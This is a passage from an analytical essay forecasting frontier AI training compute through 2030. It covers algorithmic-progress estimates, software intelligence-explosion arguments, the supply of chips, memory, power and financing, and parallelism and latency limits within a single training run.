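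Scher and the critic disagreed less than they seemed to. The critic predicted that the compute needed to match one leading DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold in the next year, with a range of roughly 4x to 63x. So even a sceptic finds a catch-up rate well above 3x a year plausible. That rate is suited to estimating how soon a smaller company could train a model as good as GPT-4, but forecasting the best models requires the frontier rate, which is probably lower.

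Several frontier estimates are close to 3x or 4x a year, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, compares three of them. The first is from the 2024 study of training compute. The second starts from the falling prices of open models and removes the part due to cheaper hardware, so it reflects the cost of running a model, which need not fall at the same rate as the cost of training one. The third is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

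The Epoch AI essay compares the published estimates and settles on about 10x a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. It describes this as a personal guess that could change from day to day. Over five years, that interval would compound to between 32x and more than 300 million x.

### Better data

If algorithms improved 10x a year, they would have become about a million times more efficient between GPT-2, in 2019, and DeepSeek-V3, almost six years later. Epoch AI notes that the designs of the two models don't look different enough to explain a gain that large.

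Much of the missing gain may come from better training data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) contrasts Meta's Llama 2, which was trained mostly on barely filtered web pages, with Alibaba's Qwen3, which was also trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 probably contains more information about obscure web content, such as forum posts from 2008, but no benchmark tests for it.

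Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate the gains from model design and from data by experiment. They changed the model from GPT-2's design to that of OLMo 2, a recent open model. They changed the data from a 2019 collection of about nine billion tokens, taken from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to a far larger 2025 collection whose makers had trained a classifier to pick out useful text. Most of the gain came from the data, but Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that work on model design mattered much less.

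Better data counts as algorithmic progress under the usual definition because it reduces the compute needed to reach a given score. But while training on thousands of exam-style questions reduces the compute a model needs to pass an exam, it may not reduce the compute needed for other tasks.

### Gains that grow with scale

Another explanation is that some methods help more as models get larger. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to find such methods. They first changed one component at a time in a small *Transformer*, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The separate savings, including the one from replacing the older LSTM design with the Transformer, multiplied to 21.7x, but combining the changes saved only 7.9x. Small improvements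 evidently overlap, so a forecaster can't simply multiply the gains that different papers report.

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. The advantage grew with scale because the Transformer's error falls more steeply than the LSTM's as compute increases.

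Suppose reducible error falls as C^(−a) for the old design and as C^(−b) for the new one, where C is compute and b is larger than a. To match the new design at compute C, the old one needs an amount proportional to C^(b/a). The efficiency gain is the ratio of the two amounts:

gain ∝ C^(b/a − 1)

If a and b are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If b is larger, the gain grows with compute, even if nobody has a new idea.

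An early form of the Transformer was 352 times as efficient as an LSTM when extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the scale the study assumes for 2023. At that scale, the Chinchilla finding, which led developers to train smaller models on more data, contributed another 3.7x, and everything else contributed about 2.6x. Multiplied together, these gains come to 3,360x since 2012, or 2.1x a year. The Transformer and the Chinchilla finding, the two changes that depend on scale, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the progress since 2012 may amount to only about 20x.

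This makes the measured rate of algorithmic progress depend on how fast compute grows. The study finds that the advantage of modern Transformers over LSTMs rises 63% a year when training compute rises 4.1x a year. That implies a gain proportional to about C^0.35, which gives:

| Growth in raw compute | Growth in the measured gain over LSTMs |
|---|---|
| 4.1x a year | 1.63x a year |
| 2.5x a year, the pace of chip sales | 1.37x a year |
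| 2x a year | 1.27x a year |
| None | None |

If compute stopped growing, a large part of measured algorithmic progress would stop too. Forecasters who expect a shortage of chips or money therefore can't assume that algorithms will keep improving at the same rate and make up for the shortage.

The same Transformers can show rapid efficiency growth or none, depending on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of larger and larger Transformers, all with the same modern refinement, which makes them twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays twofold. Today's developers already use Transformers, so projections of effective compute from today's models should not count Transformers' growing advantage over LSTMs as future progress.

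These results extrapolate far beyond the experiments behind them. The largest Transformer tested had 29 million parameters, about 1/6,000 as many as GPT-3, and 2023 compute budgets were 10,000 to 100,000 times larger than those tested. The study also relies on other people's estimates for data and leaves out post-training. Epoch AI adds that models recently improved for about a year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. So algorithmic progress would probably slow without more compute, but there is little reason to expect it to stop.

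### Could software keep up the rate alone?

Some researchers expect software progress to speed up even if hardware doesn't improve, because AI will take over the research. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, makes this argument. It estimates that software efficiency was already doubling about every six months, or about a thousandfold every five years. If AI systems did all the research, better software would allow more or better AI researchers to run on the same chips, and they would improve the software further. But researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each later improvement takes more effort.

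The outcome depends on a number called the *returns to research effort*, r. If doubling all the research effort ever spent also doubles software efficiency, r is 1. If it quadruples efficiency, r is 2. Suppose that AI does all the research and that its output rises in proportion to software efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling takes six months.

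| Returns, r | Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | twice as long as the last | about 500 years |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 12 years |
| 1 | the same time | 5 years |
| 1.25 | 13% less time | 3 years |
| 2 | 29% less time | 20 months |

Software alone would sustain the thousandfold rate if r were 1 and exceed it if r were higher. Forethought compared how fast software had improved with how fast the number of researchers had grown, and estimated that r was probably above 1. Other estimates fall on both sides of 1, and a modest error in r is enough to change the result from three years to twelve.

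The value of r is calculated from estimates of algorithmic progress, so problems with those estimates also affect r. Epoch AI points out that earlier calculations assumed software progress of 3x a year. If the true figure is 10x and research effort grew as fast as assumed, r roughly doubles. But the calculations also attribute all the progress to research effort. If much of it came from running a few good ideas at larger scale, research effort achieved less than assumed, and r is too high. Epoch AI is unsure which correction is larger, but thinks the feedback loop is less likely to run away than it had seemed.

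Compute also limits research. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, among others, have examined the objection that automated researchers, like human ones, need chips for their experiments. A million of them sharing today's chips would spend much of their time waiting. Suppose research output is proportional to the square root of the number of researchers times the square root of the compute for experiments. With compute fixed, doubling the researchers raises output by only 41%, and r has to exceed 2, not 1, before progress speeds up. If researchers can't substitute for compute at all, adding more of them doesn't raise output.

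So the dispute is largely about how far cleverness can replace experiments. Forethought replies that with better algorithms, experiments and training runs need less compute, so a fixed stock of chips can do more of them each year. This argument works for ideas that researchers can test on small models, but less well for ideas that help only at large scale. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that looked good in small experiments and failed in large ones. An idea with the opposite pattern would be hard to find without large experiments, because it would look useless in small ones. Automated researchers might still choose their experiments better than people do, or find data that improves models without increasing their scale.

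Data could also be a bottleneck, since an AI meant to do every job may need examples of every job. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes a determined search for a shortage that would stop progress from speeding up, which found only ones that would slow it down. This is one analyst's argument, and nobody can test it until AI does far more of the research.

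METR attributed a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic mostly to AI, which is some evidence that AI is already speeding up research. The timing alone would not prove that AI was the cause. Ho and colleagues found a similar speed-up, 1.95x, in frontier models from April 2024, and they linked the faster progress of the following year to reasoning models. Their method also detected speed-ups in 38% of simulations in which progress was steady. METR's explanation deserves more weight than a break in a public trend because METR saw the company's internal records.

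Even if METR is right, a single speed-up is not a runaway loop. If AI made research twice as fast, algorithmic progress would rise from 3x to 9x a year and stay there. For progress to accelerate further, the better models would have to speed up research again, by enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, estimate whether this is happening. They trace how a gain in one part of AI development affects the next, and multiply the effects around each loop. For example, if a 10% improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further 4% improvement, the next round adds only 1.6%, and the effect dies away. Their rough calculation suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.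 The researchers also separate skill at AI research benchmarks from skill at other valuable work, because AI might become much better at those benchmarks without becoming much more useful elsewhere.

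## How to check the supply of chips, memory, power and money

Better algorithms can't fully replace growth in compute, so progress still depends on the supply of chips, electricity and money. A thousandfold increase in raw training compute over Grok 4 would require a training run of 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP by July 2030.

In August 2024, Epoch AI published a detailed estimate of how large a training run could be by 2030, given the limits on power, chips, training data and the delays inside a run. It concluded that 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, which is 10,000 times GPT-4's compute and 400 times Grok 4's. If compute grew 4x a year from Grok 4, it would reach that level in late 2029. Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit and chips the second, and it left open whether anyone would pay for such a run. Its method still works with figures from late 2026, though some of the answers change.

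### The 2024 estimate

To find how much power a run needs, Epoch AI started from a known one and scaled it up. An H100 draws 700 watts, or about 1,700 with its share of the servers, networking and cooling. The 16,000 H100s that trained Llama 3.1 405B therefore needed about 27 megawatts (MW), as much as 23,000 American homes use on average. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much per watt by 2030, 8-bit numbers to double that, and runs to last three times as long:

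5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 208

208 × 27 MW ≈ 5.6 gigawatts (GW)

Epoch AI rounded this to 6 GW. A gigawatt is 1,000 MW, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

The estimate of supply starts with the capacity of all American data centres, which was about 40 GW in 2024. Growth of 15% a year would bring that to 90 GW by 2030. Websites, cloud storage and other ordinary uses would need about 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. Epoch AI guessed that the largest company would have a third of this and could put 80% of its share into one training run. That run would get about 8 GW, or 26% of the power available for AI.

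The chip estimate assumed that the number of chips produced would grow 30% to 100% a year and that new chips would be faster. It then subtracted the chips that competitors would use and those that would be busy serving customers. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs almost 20 million H100-equivalents, and the median estimate was that 100 million could be available for one run.

| Limit | Available to one run by 2030 | Largest run it allows (FLOP) |
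|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |

The ranges for power and chips overlap so much that it is uncertain which limit is lower. Epoch AI also based its power estimate on forecasts by utilities and analysts, and a determined buyer might get more than they predict.

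### How fast chips are arriving

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after ChatGPT appeared. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. They may also reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July 2026.

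The 2024 estimate assumed that the number of chips would grow 1.3x to 2x a year and their speed 1.44x, which together make 1.9x to 2.9x. Actual growth of 2.5x a year is in the upper half of that range, so the forecast for chips has held up so far.

These figures are rough estimates, because chip companies seldom publish how many chips they sell. Epoch AI infers the numbers from revenue, prices and press reports, and the high end of most of its ranges is about twice the low end. It is most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Amazon. It also counts chips delivered, some of which may sit unused for months until a building and a power supply are ready.

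The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI's count had grown about 3.3x a year since 2022, so around 10 million of the 15 million arrived in 2025. If deliveries keep growing 2.5x a year, the world will have about 680 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2030.

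A developer can outgrow this supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. If its compute grows 4x a year and the world's grows 2.5x, its share rises 1.6-fold each year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Starting from 25%, they would use 40% in 2026, 64% in 2027 and 102% in 2028. So together they can grow 4x a year for about three years, or longer if chip production speeds up.

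A single company could keep growing for longer before it reached the limit of chip supply. Epoch AI calculates from OpenAI's disclosed power capacity that the company had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That was about 11% of the world total, and OpenAI's share would take almost five years to reach 100%. Google DeepMind may have had nearly as many or more, since Epoch AI puts its total between 1 million and 2.5 million.

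A single run starts from an even smaller share. The 200,000 chips in Colossus when Grok 4 was in training were about 2.4% of the world's total in mid-2025. If that share grew 1.6-fold a year, it would reach 26% after five years. The 2024 estimate allowed one run at most 26%, so one thousandfold step would use up nearly all the room for the share to grow.

Developers can stretch the room by using chips better. Suppose the run of 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP lasts six months (1.57 × 10⁷ seconds) and uses 8-bit numbers throughout, at 40% utilisation:

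5 × 10²⁹ / (2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 1.57 × 10⁷) ≈ 40 million H100-equivalents

That is 6% of 680 million, which leaves about three more years before the share reaches 26%. But lower precision and longer runs can't keep providing savings, and once those savings stop, the largest run can grow no faster than the supply of chips.

### Customers compete with training

Chips that are running models for customers can't train the next model at the same time. The 2024 estimate assumed that a leading company could put 80% of its compute into training, but Anthropic's accounts for 2025 suggest a lower share. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for training and research that year and about $2.7 billion on running its models for customers. Training and research therefore took 60% of this spending, and that includes experiments as well as the final training runs.

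In *The Epoch Brief* (2026), two Epoch AI researchers estimate that the number of tokens the world's chips can serve is growing 3x to 4x a year, while demand is growing about 10x. The estimate is informal, and they call the comparison difficult. Still, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic's customers have already faced usage limits and outages because its servers couldn't keep up.

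Serving capacity has grown faster than raw computing power. Epoch AI found that capacity for *agentic* work, in which a model carries out a long task in many steps, rose 4.6x in a year while computing power rose 2.6x. If customer demand still pushed training's share of computing power down from 80% to 40%, the largest training run would be half the size it could have been. With runs growing 4x a year, that is a delay of six months. Competition from customers therefore matters little to a growth forecast, provided training's share eventually stops falling.

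### Packaging and memory

An AI chip has parts from different factories, and the scarcest part limits how many chips anyone can finish. The *logic die* is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. Stacks of *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM) beside it hold the network's parameters and deliver them fast enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. *Advanced packaging* joins the two. The main version, which the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC calls CoWoS, mounts both on one base.

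Packaging and HBM, not logic dies, limited AI chip production in 2025, according to a March 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The 2024 estimate had predicted this. Two million H100s, about a year's output at the time, would have used only 5% of TSMC's capacity in the relevant manufacturing process. If AI companies need more logic dies, they can outbid phone and laptop makers for the rest of that capacity. Epoch AI calculated that all of TSMC's most advanced production would support training runs of 10³⁰ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, several times more than the chip limit in the table.

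Packaging has no such reserve, because AI chips already use most of the capacity. Increasing output requires new plants, equipment from many suppliers and specially trained staff. TSMC has expanded quickly so far. It planned to go from about 15,000 wafers a month in December 2023 to about 34,000 a month in December 2024, and then to grow by 60% a year through 2026.

Memory is probably the harder of the two. HBM is made from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones, and much of its growth in 2024 came from factories that switched from ordinary DRAM, which leaves less memory for everything else. Only three companies make DRAM on a large scale, and the shortage has given them unprecedented power over prices, according to the investment bank Jefferies, cited in New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026).

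Despite the shortage, memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory can deliver data, has so far grown faster than computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the total bandwidth of the HBM shipped with AI chips has grown 4.0x to 4.5x a year. Part of that growth comes from faster memory in each chip, so the number of stacks has grown more slowly. The growth in bandwidth may also explain why serving capacity has outpaced raw computing power, since a model that writes one token at a time spends much of its time loading parameters from memory.

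Shipments can also jump when a supplier gets the parts. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. Their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's estimate, because the newer chips are also faster. One company's jump doesn't prove the shortage is over, because Broadcom may have gotten packaging and memory that a competitor would otherwise have used.

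During a memory shortage, buyers with enough money will still get chips, so a sudden stop is unlikely. But they will pay more, and performance per dollar will improve more slowly. Anyone who expects performance per dollar to keep improving by about 1.4x a year is also assuming that memory prices will not rise enough to offset the gain.

### Sites and electricity

Colossus 2, still the largest site, has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than the 1.1 million that Epoch AI projected in June 2026. Epoch AI estimated the site's power capacity at about 946 MW in September, 35 times the power needed to train Llama 3.1.

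No site on the June list is due to be clearly larger until October 2027. Several will then reach that size within a few months of one another if their builders keep to schedule.

| Site | Main user | Expected | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | Operating | 1.5 million |
| Goodnight | Google DeepMind | October 2027 | 2.0 million |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | Not known | November 2027 | 3.5 million |
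| Hyperion | Meta | January 2028 | 3.7 million |
| Stargate UAE | OpenAI | January 2028 | 2.0 million |
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | March 2028 | 1.7 million |

If the record for one site kept doubling every seven months, it would reach about 5 million by January 2028, so Hyperion would fall somewhat short of the trend. Hyperion would still be large enough for the thousandfold rate. A 90-day run on the whole site, with 8-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, would use 2.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is 46 times Grok 4's compute, and growth of 4x a year would require 45 times by April 2028. A developer would have to give the entire site to one run, which is difficult when customers are waiting to use it, or spread the run over several sites.

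Power has grown more slowly than computing capacity because newer chips do more computation per watt. The record for power at one site has doubled every ten months, or 2.3x a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that continues, the largest site will draw about 15 GW at the start of 2030. The 2024 method happens to give the same figure for a run of 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, scaling up from 6 GW for 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Starting from Colossus 2's power per chip and assuming efficiency gains of 1.28x a year gives a lower figure, about 11 GW.

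A single site of 11 to 15 GW seems unlikely. In the 2024 estimate, anything above 10 GW in one place was judged unlikely, because all the data centres in Northern Virginia, the largest cluster in the United States, were together expected to need about that much by 2030. A run of that size would therefore have to draw on several regions. Google probably trained Gemini Ultra in more than one data centre, and Epoch AI thought the links between sites would be easier to provide than the electricity.

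The delay in getting electricity comes mostly from the grid. The largest data centres now take less than two years to build from bare ground. In 2024, a new power plant in the United States waited five years on average for permission to connect to the grid, a transformer took up to two years to arrive, and a transmission line took about ten years to complete. A company that relies on the grid can therefore have a finished building full of chips before it has the electricity to run them.

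Many companies avoid the queue by putting the power plant next to the data centre. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, and power costs little compared with the chips. A gas plant costs about $900 per kilowatt, or $2,500 with equipment to capture the carbon dioxide. That comes to $1,500 to $4,000 for one H100, plus about $2,000 to run the plant. The chip itself costs around $30,000, so power adds 20% at most. Epoch AI expected this figure to reach 40% by 2030, because chips get cheaper faster than they get more efficient, so a dollar's worth of chips would draw twice as much power.

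Forecasts of AI's total power use have already proved too cautious. The 2024 estimate allowed 30 GW for AI in the United States by 2030. Epoch AI calculates that the AI chips sold worldwide through 2025 would already need about 30 GW to run all at once, about as much as New York State uses at its peak. The two figures are not quite comparable, since the first covers only one country and the second assumes that every chip is installed and running at full capacity. But the chips sold through 2023 in the same records would have needed only about 3.5 GW. Even if those early records are incomplete, demand has grown far faster than the 47% a year in the 2024 estimate, and builders have found power for most of it.

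### Who pays

Five American companies, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, pay for most of the hardware. These *hyperscalers*, as the industry calls them, held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. They rent much of it to AI developers.

Until recently the big technology companies could build data centres out of their earnings. Epoch AI compared their capital spending (what they pay for buildings and equipment) with their *operating cash flow* (the cash their businesses bring in before any investment). From the spring of 2023 to early 2026, capital spending grew about 70% a year and cash flow grew 23%. On those trends, capital spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, though a different starting point for the trends shifts that date by about a quarter. When the analysis came out in June,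 Oracle's capital spending already exceeded its cash flow, and Amazon's was about to. Alphabet's would do so in early 2027, Meta's later that year and Microsoft's in 2028.

All five companies still report rising profits, because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over its working life. But Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, even though its operating cash flow rose 30%, according to The Next Web (2026).

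This matters for chips because spending explains most of their growth. If spending rises 1.7x a year while chips' performance per dollar improves about 1.4x a year, the computing power bought grows 1.7 × 1.4 ≈ 2.4x a year, close to the 2.5x growth in chip sales since 2024. The comparison is rough, since capital spending also pays for warehouses and offices. If spending levels off, new capacity can grow only as fast as performance per dollar, about 1.4x a year.

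Financial analysts expect hyperscalers' capital spending to level off. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows $416 billion in 2025, $777 billion in 2026 and $1.1 trillion in 2027, then hardly any change until 2030. If price-performance improves 1.4x a year, that spending would result in about 280 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the start of 2030, compared with 680 million under steady growth of 2.5x a year. A run that needs 40 million would then take 14% of the 280 million, still less than the 26% that Epoch AI thought possible.

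These forecasts deserve limited trust and are a poor guide to 2030. Between January and July 2026, analysts raised their forecast of that same year's spending by about half, from roughly $485 billion to $730 billion.

A forecast that investment will keep growing rapidly also has a difficulty, because it would take up a much larger share of the economy. Investment in computing infrastructure was 1.4% of US economic output in early 2026, twice its earlier share. If it grew 70% a year for another four years and the economy did not grow, it would reach nearly 12% of output.

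### Borrowing against future revenue

When cash runs short, companies can borrow or sell shares. The Decoder reports that Alphabet has raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon has sold bonds. FactSet (2026) describes a general turn towards debt, new shares and leases. Alphabet and Amazon are old companies with large profits, so a harder test is whether lenders will also lend to a young AI developer.

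Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how Anthropic financed spending far larger than its revenue. In November 2025, with less than $9 billion in yearly revenue, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American data centres. For the chips, investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company created only for this deal, which buys more than 1 GW of TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the loans. Broadcom, which profits from every TPU, has promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charge 5.75% interest on the largest guaranteed part and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that has no guarantee. Another $15.2 billion of debt, guaranteed by Google, pays for five data centres.

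Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, and the $4.5 billion lent without a guarantee is good evidence for that. The evidence about later years is weaker. Broadcom and its partners say the arrangement could support more than 20 GW by the end of 2028. The chips and buildings in Anthropic's deals cost about $45 billion per gigawatt, so 20 GW would cost around $900 billion, and guarantees in the same proportion would come to about $600 billion. A slump that made AI developers stop paying would also hurt Broadcom's business, which could leave it less able to honor its guarantees.

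### What revenue would have to do

AI developers' spending on compute is growing even faster than the hyperscalers' capital spending. Anthropic's rises 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At 4x a year, its annual spending rate would reach about $640 billion by late 2028 and $2.6 trillion by late 2029, more than twice what analysts expect all five hyperscalers to invest in 2029.

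Revenue has kept pace so far. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue rose from a yearly rate of $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion one year later. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and had passed $47 billion by May 2026.

A developer that spent a fifth of a year's revenue on the $100 billion run of mid-2030 would need revenue of $500 billion. That is around 11 times Anthropic's revenue in May 2026, and reaching it would take growth of 1.8x a year. If the run took only a tenth of revenue, the developer would need $1 trillion and growth of 2.1x a year. Both rates are well below recent growth. But You and Bye note that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue extremely rarely grow over 100% a year. This developer would have to grow roughly that fast for four years in a row, starting from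 $47 billion.

The developer, or whoever it rents from, would also have to build the cluster before the revenue arrived. At $45 billion per gigawatt, a cluster of 11 to 15 GW costs $500 billion to $675 billion, though it could be somewhat cheaper by 2030. The cluster would keep earning money after the training run, so the run itself costs much less than the hardware.

### Will supply follow demand?

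Optimists argue that shortages are temporary, because when demand exceeds supply, prices and profits rise and suppliers build more. The potential market is huge, since the world pays about $60 trillion a year in wages. The consultancy McKinsey expects demand for data centres to reach 156 GW by 2030, which could take close to $7 trillion of investment, according to The Information. If all of it wore out in five years, replacing it would take $1.4 trillion a year in AI revenue, or 2.3% of the world's wages. That is not an absurd amount for a technology that can do a fair share of office work.

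The United States has already built power plants at the pace that the world's AI industry may soon need. It added 250 GW of gas power between 2000 and 2010, an average of 25 GW a year. Analysts expect hyperscalers to spend $1.1 trillion in 2027, which would pay for about 24 GW of AI data centres at $45 billion per gigawatt.

The step from demand to revenue is a weak point in the argument. Demand for tokens may grow 10x a year, but Epoch AI reports that the cost of running a model of fixed ability has fallen 9x to 900x a year, depending on the ability. If prices fall with costs, customers can buy ten times as many tokens for little more than they paid before. Revenue has still risen steeply, because customers have moved to better, more expensive models and given them more work. It will keep rising only if customers find each new generation worth paying for.

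Timing is the other difficulty. Axios points out that AI developers have to order capacity before they know how many customers they will have. They lose money on idle chips if they order too much, and lose customers if they order too little. The risk is worse for companies earlier in the supply chain. A memory maker that builds a factory for 2029 needs AI spending to hold up for years after that, and Jefferies is already warning of overinvestment. If even one of the three DRAM companies is cautious about expanding, it could slow down everyone else, however much money the hyperscalers have.

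Some people in the business say capital is already the main bottleneck. The Information drew that conclusion from a panel with executives of Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. These smaller cloud companies depend more on outside finance than Alphabet or Microsoft do, so their experience is probably an early sign of what larger companies would face if lenders grew nervous.

### Which limit binds first

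| Limit | What a run of 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP by mid-2030 needs | Supply in prospect |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A cluster worth about $500 billion or more | $1.1 to $1.2 trillion a year from all five hyperscalers, on analysts' forecasts |
| Power | 11 to 15 GW, across several sites | 8 GW for one run in the 2024 estimate, which now looks low |
| Memory and packaging | 40 million finished H100-equivalents | 280 to 680 million worldwide |
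| Logic dies | The same | The same, with a large reserve in phone and laptop chips |

The main limits change over time. Until late 2027, memory and packaging limit how many chips the world gets, and how many of them one developer can use in one place depends on when a few large sites open. Neither limit keeps the largest training run below the thousandfold rate, because Colossus 2 alone could do 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, more than twice the 4 × 10²⁷ that rate requires by the end of 2026.

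Money is likely to become the first limit, from about 2028. It is the only one of the four whose present growth rate already exceeds what its usual source can supply. The $500 billion cluster would cost about as much as all five hyperscalers together spend on capital in five months, and a single developer would need all of that money. Power comes next, because companies can build it quickly only if they plan three to five years ahead, and few will commit to 15 GW before they know they can pay for the chips. Memory and packaging come third, and the supply of logic dies comes last.

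Power was the first limit in the 2024 estimate partly because the estimate did not count money as a limit. Its order of limits would be right again if investors kept paying. For example, if capital spending reached $2 trillion a year, the industry would need about 44 GW of new power capacity annually, nearly twice the average of 25 GW of gas power that the United States added each year between 2000 and 2010.

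## How to check the limits inside a single training run

A developer with 40 million H100-equivalents, and the power and money to run them, would still have to use them all to train one model at the same time. Chips in a training run constantly exchange results, and each chip spends more time waiting as more chips share the work. A thousand times more chips can therefore do much less than a thousand times more training. The thousandfold steps below all refer to raw training compute.

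### One training step

A program trains a network in steps. In each step, it processes a *batch* of text and then changes the parameters once. GPT-3's batches held about 4 million tokens. At that size, its 300 billion training tokens make about 75,000 steps. The steps have to happen one after another because each starts from the parameters the last one produced.

Developers divide the work of a training step among chips in several ways. They can divide the text (*data parallelism*), so that each group of chips has its own copy of the network and processes part of the batch. The groups combine their results before updating the parameters. Developers can also divide the layers (*pipeline parallelism*), so that each group handles a few layers and passes its results to the next. With eight groups and the whole batch in one piece, each group would be idle seven-eighths of the time. Cutting the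 batch into 32 pieces that follow one another through the layers reduces the idle time to 18%, and newer schedules can remove it almost entirely.

The third way is to divide the arithmetic within a layer (*tensor parallelism*). The chips then have to combine their results after every multiplication or two, so developers usually do this within one server of eight chips. Large runs use all these methods together. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, the language model Falcon-180B was trained as 64 copies, each with eight groups of layers and eight chips per group, or 4,096 chips in total.

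Each time the work is divided, the pieces get smaller, and a chip can process a small enough piece faster than the data for it can be delivered. Multiplying two square tables of numbers with d rows each takes about 2d³ FLOP but moves only about 3d² numbers. Halving d cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter. With 8-bit numbers, the tables must be at least about 900 numbers wide to keep an H100's arithmetic units from sitting idle while data arrives from memory.

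Larger models have larger tables, but the tables don't grow fast enough to keep the work per chip in each step constant. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a run with a thousand times more compute trains a model with about 32 times as many parameters on 32 times as much text. If the batch stays the same size, each step contains 32 times as much work and there are 32 times as many steps. Finishing in the same time takes a thousand times as many chips, so each chip gets only a thirty-second as much work per step.

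### When efficiency starts to fall

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, built a simulation that searches for the best way to divide a run among chips. They assumed runs of three months and looked for the run size at which utilisation drops below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. For H100s in ordinary servers, that size is about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

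The older A100 has a slightly higher threshold, 3 × 10²⁸, because arithmetic speed increased more from the A100 to the H100 than memory and network speeds did. If every H100 could communicate with every other H100 as fast as chips within a server do, the H100's threshold would rise to 4 × 10²⁹. Cutting all delays to a tenth as well would raise it to 5 × 10³¹.

Developers can go past the threshold by accepting lower efficiency. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph suggest that when the speed of data movement is the limit, utilisation typically falls in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. A thousand times as many chips would then do 100 to 180 times as much work. When unavoidable delays are the limit, adding chips does not increase the amount of work done.

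### The latency wall

The *latency wall* is the amount of training compute above which these delays stop a run from finishing in time, no matter how many chips it uses. Epoch AI gives a simplified derivation.

Each layer needs at least two multiplications as the text passes through and two more on the way back. None can start before the previous one has finished, so:

shortest step = 4 × number of layers × delay per multiplication

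A delay of 9 microseconds allows for starting the multiplication on a chip and sending the result to others. With 120 layers, a step takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, and three months have room for about 1.8 billion steps. With 4 million tokens per batch, the model can process about 7 × 10¹⁵ tokens. The Chinchilla law calls for about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model has just under 400 trillion parameters:

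largest model = (run time × batch size) / (80 × number of layers × delay)

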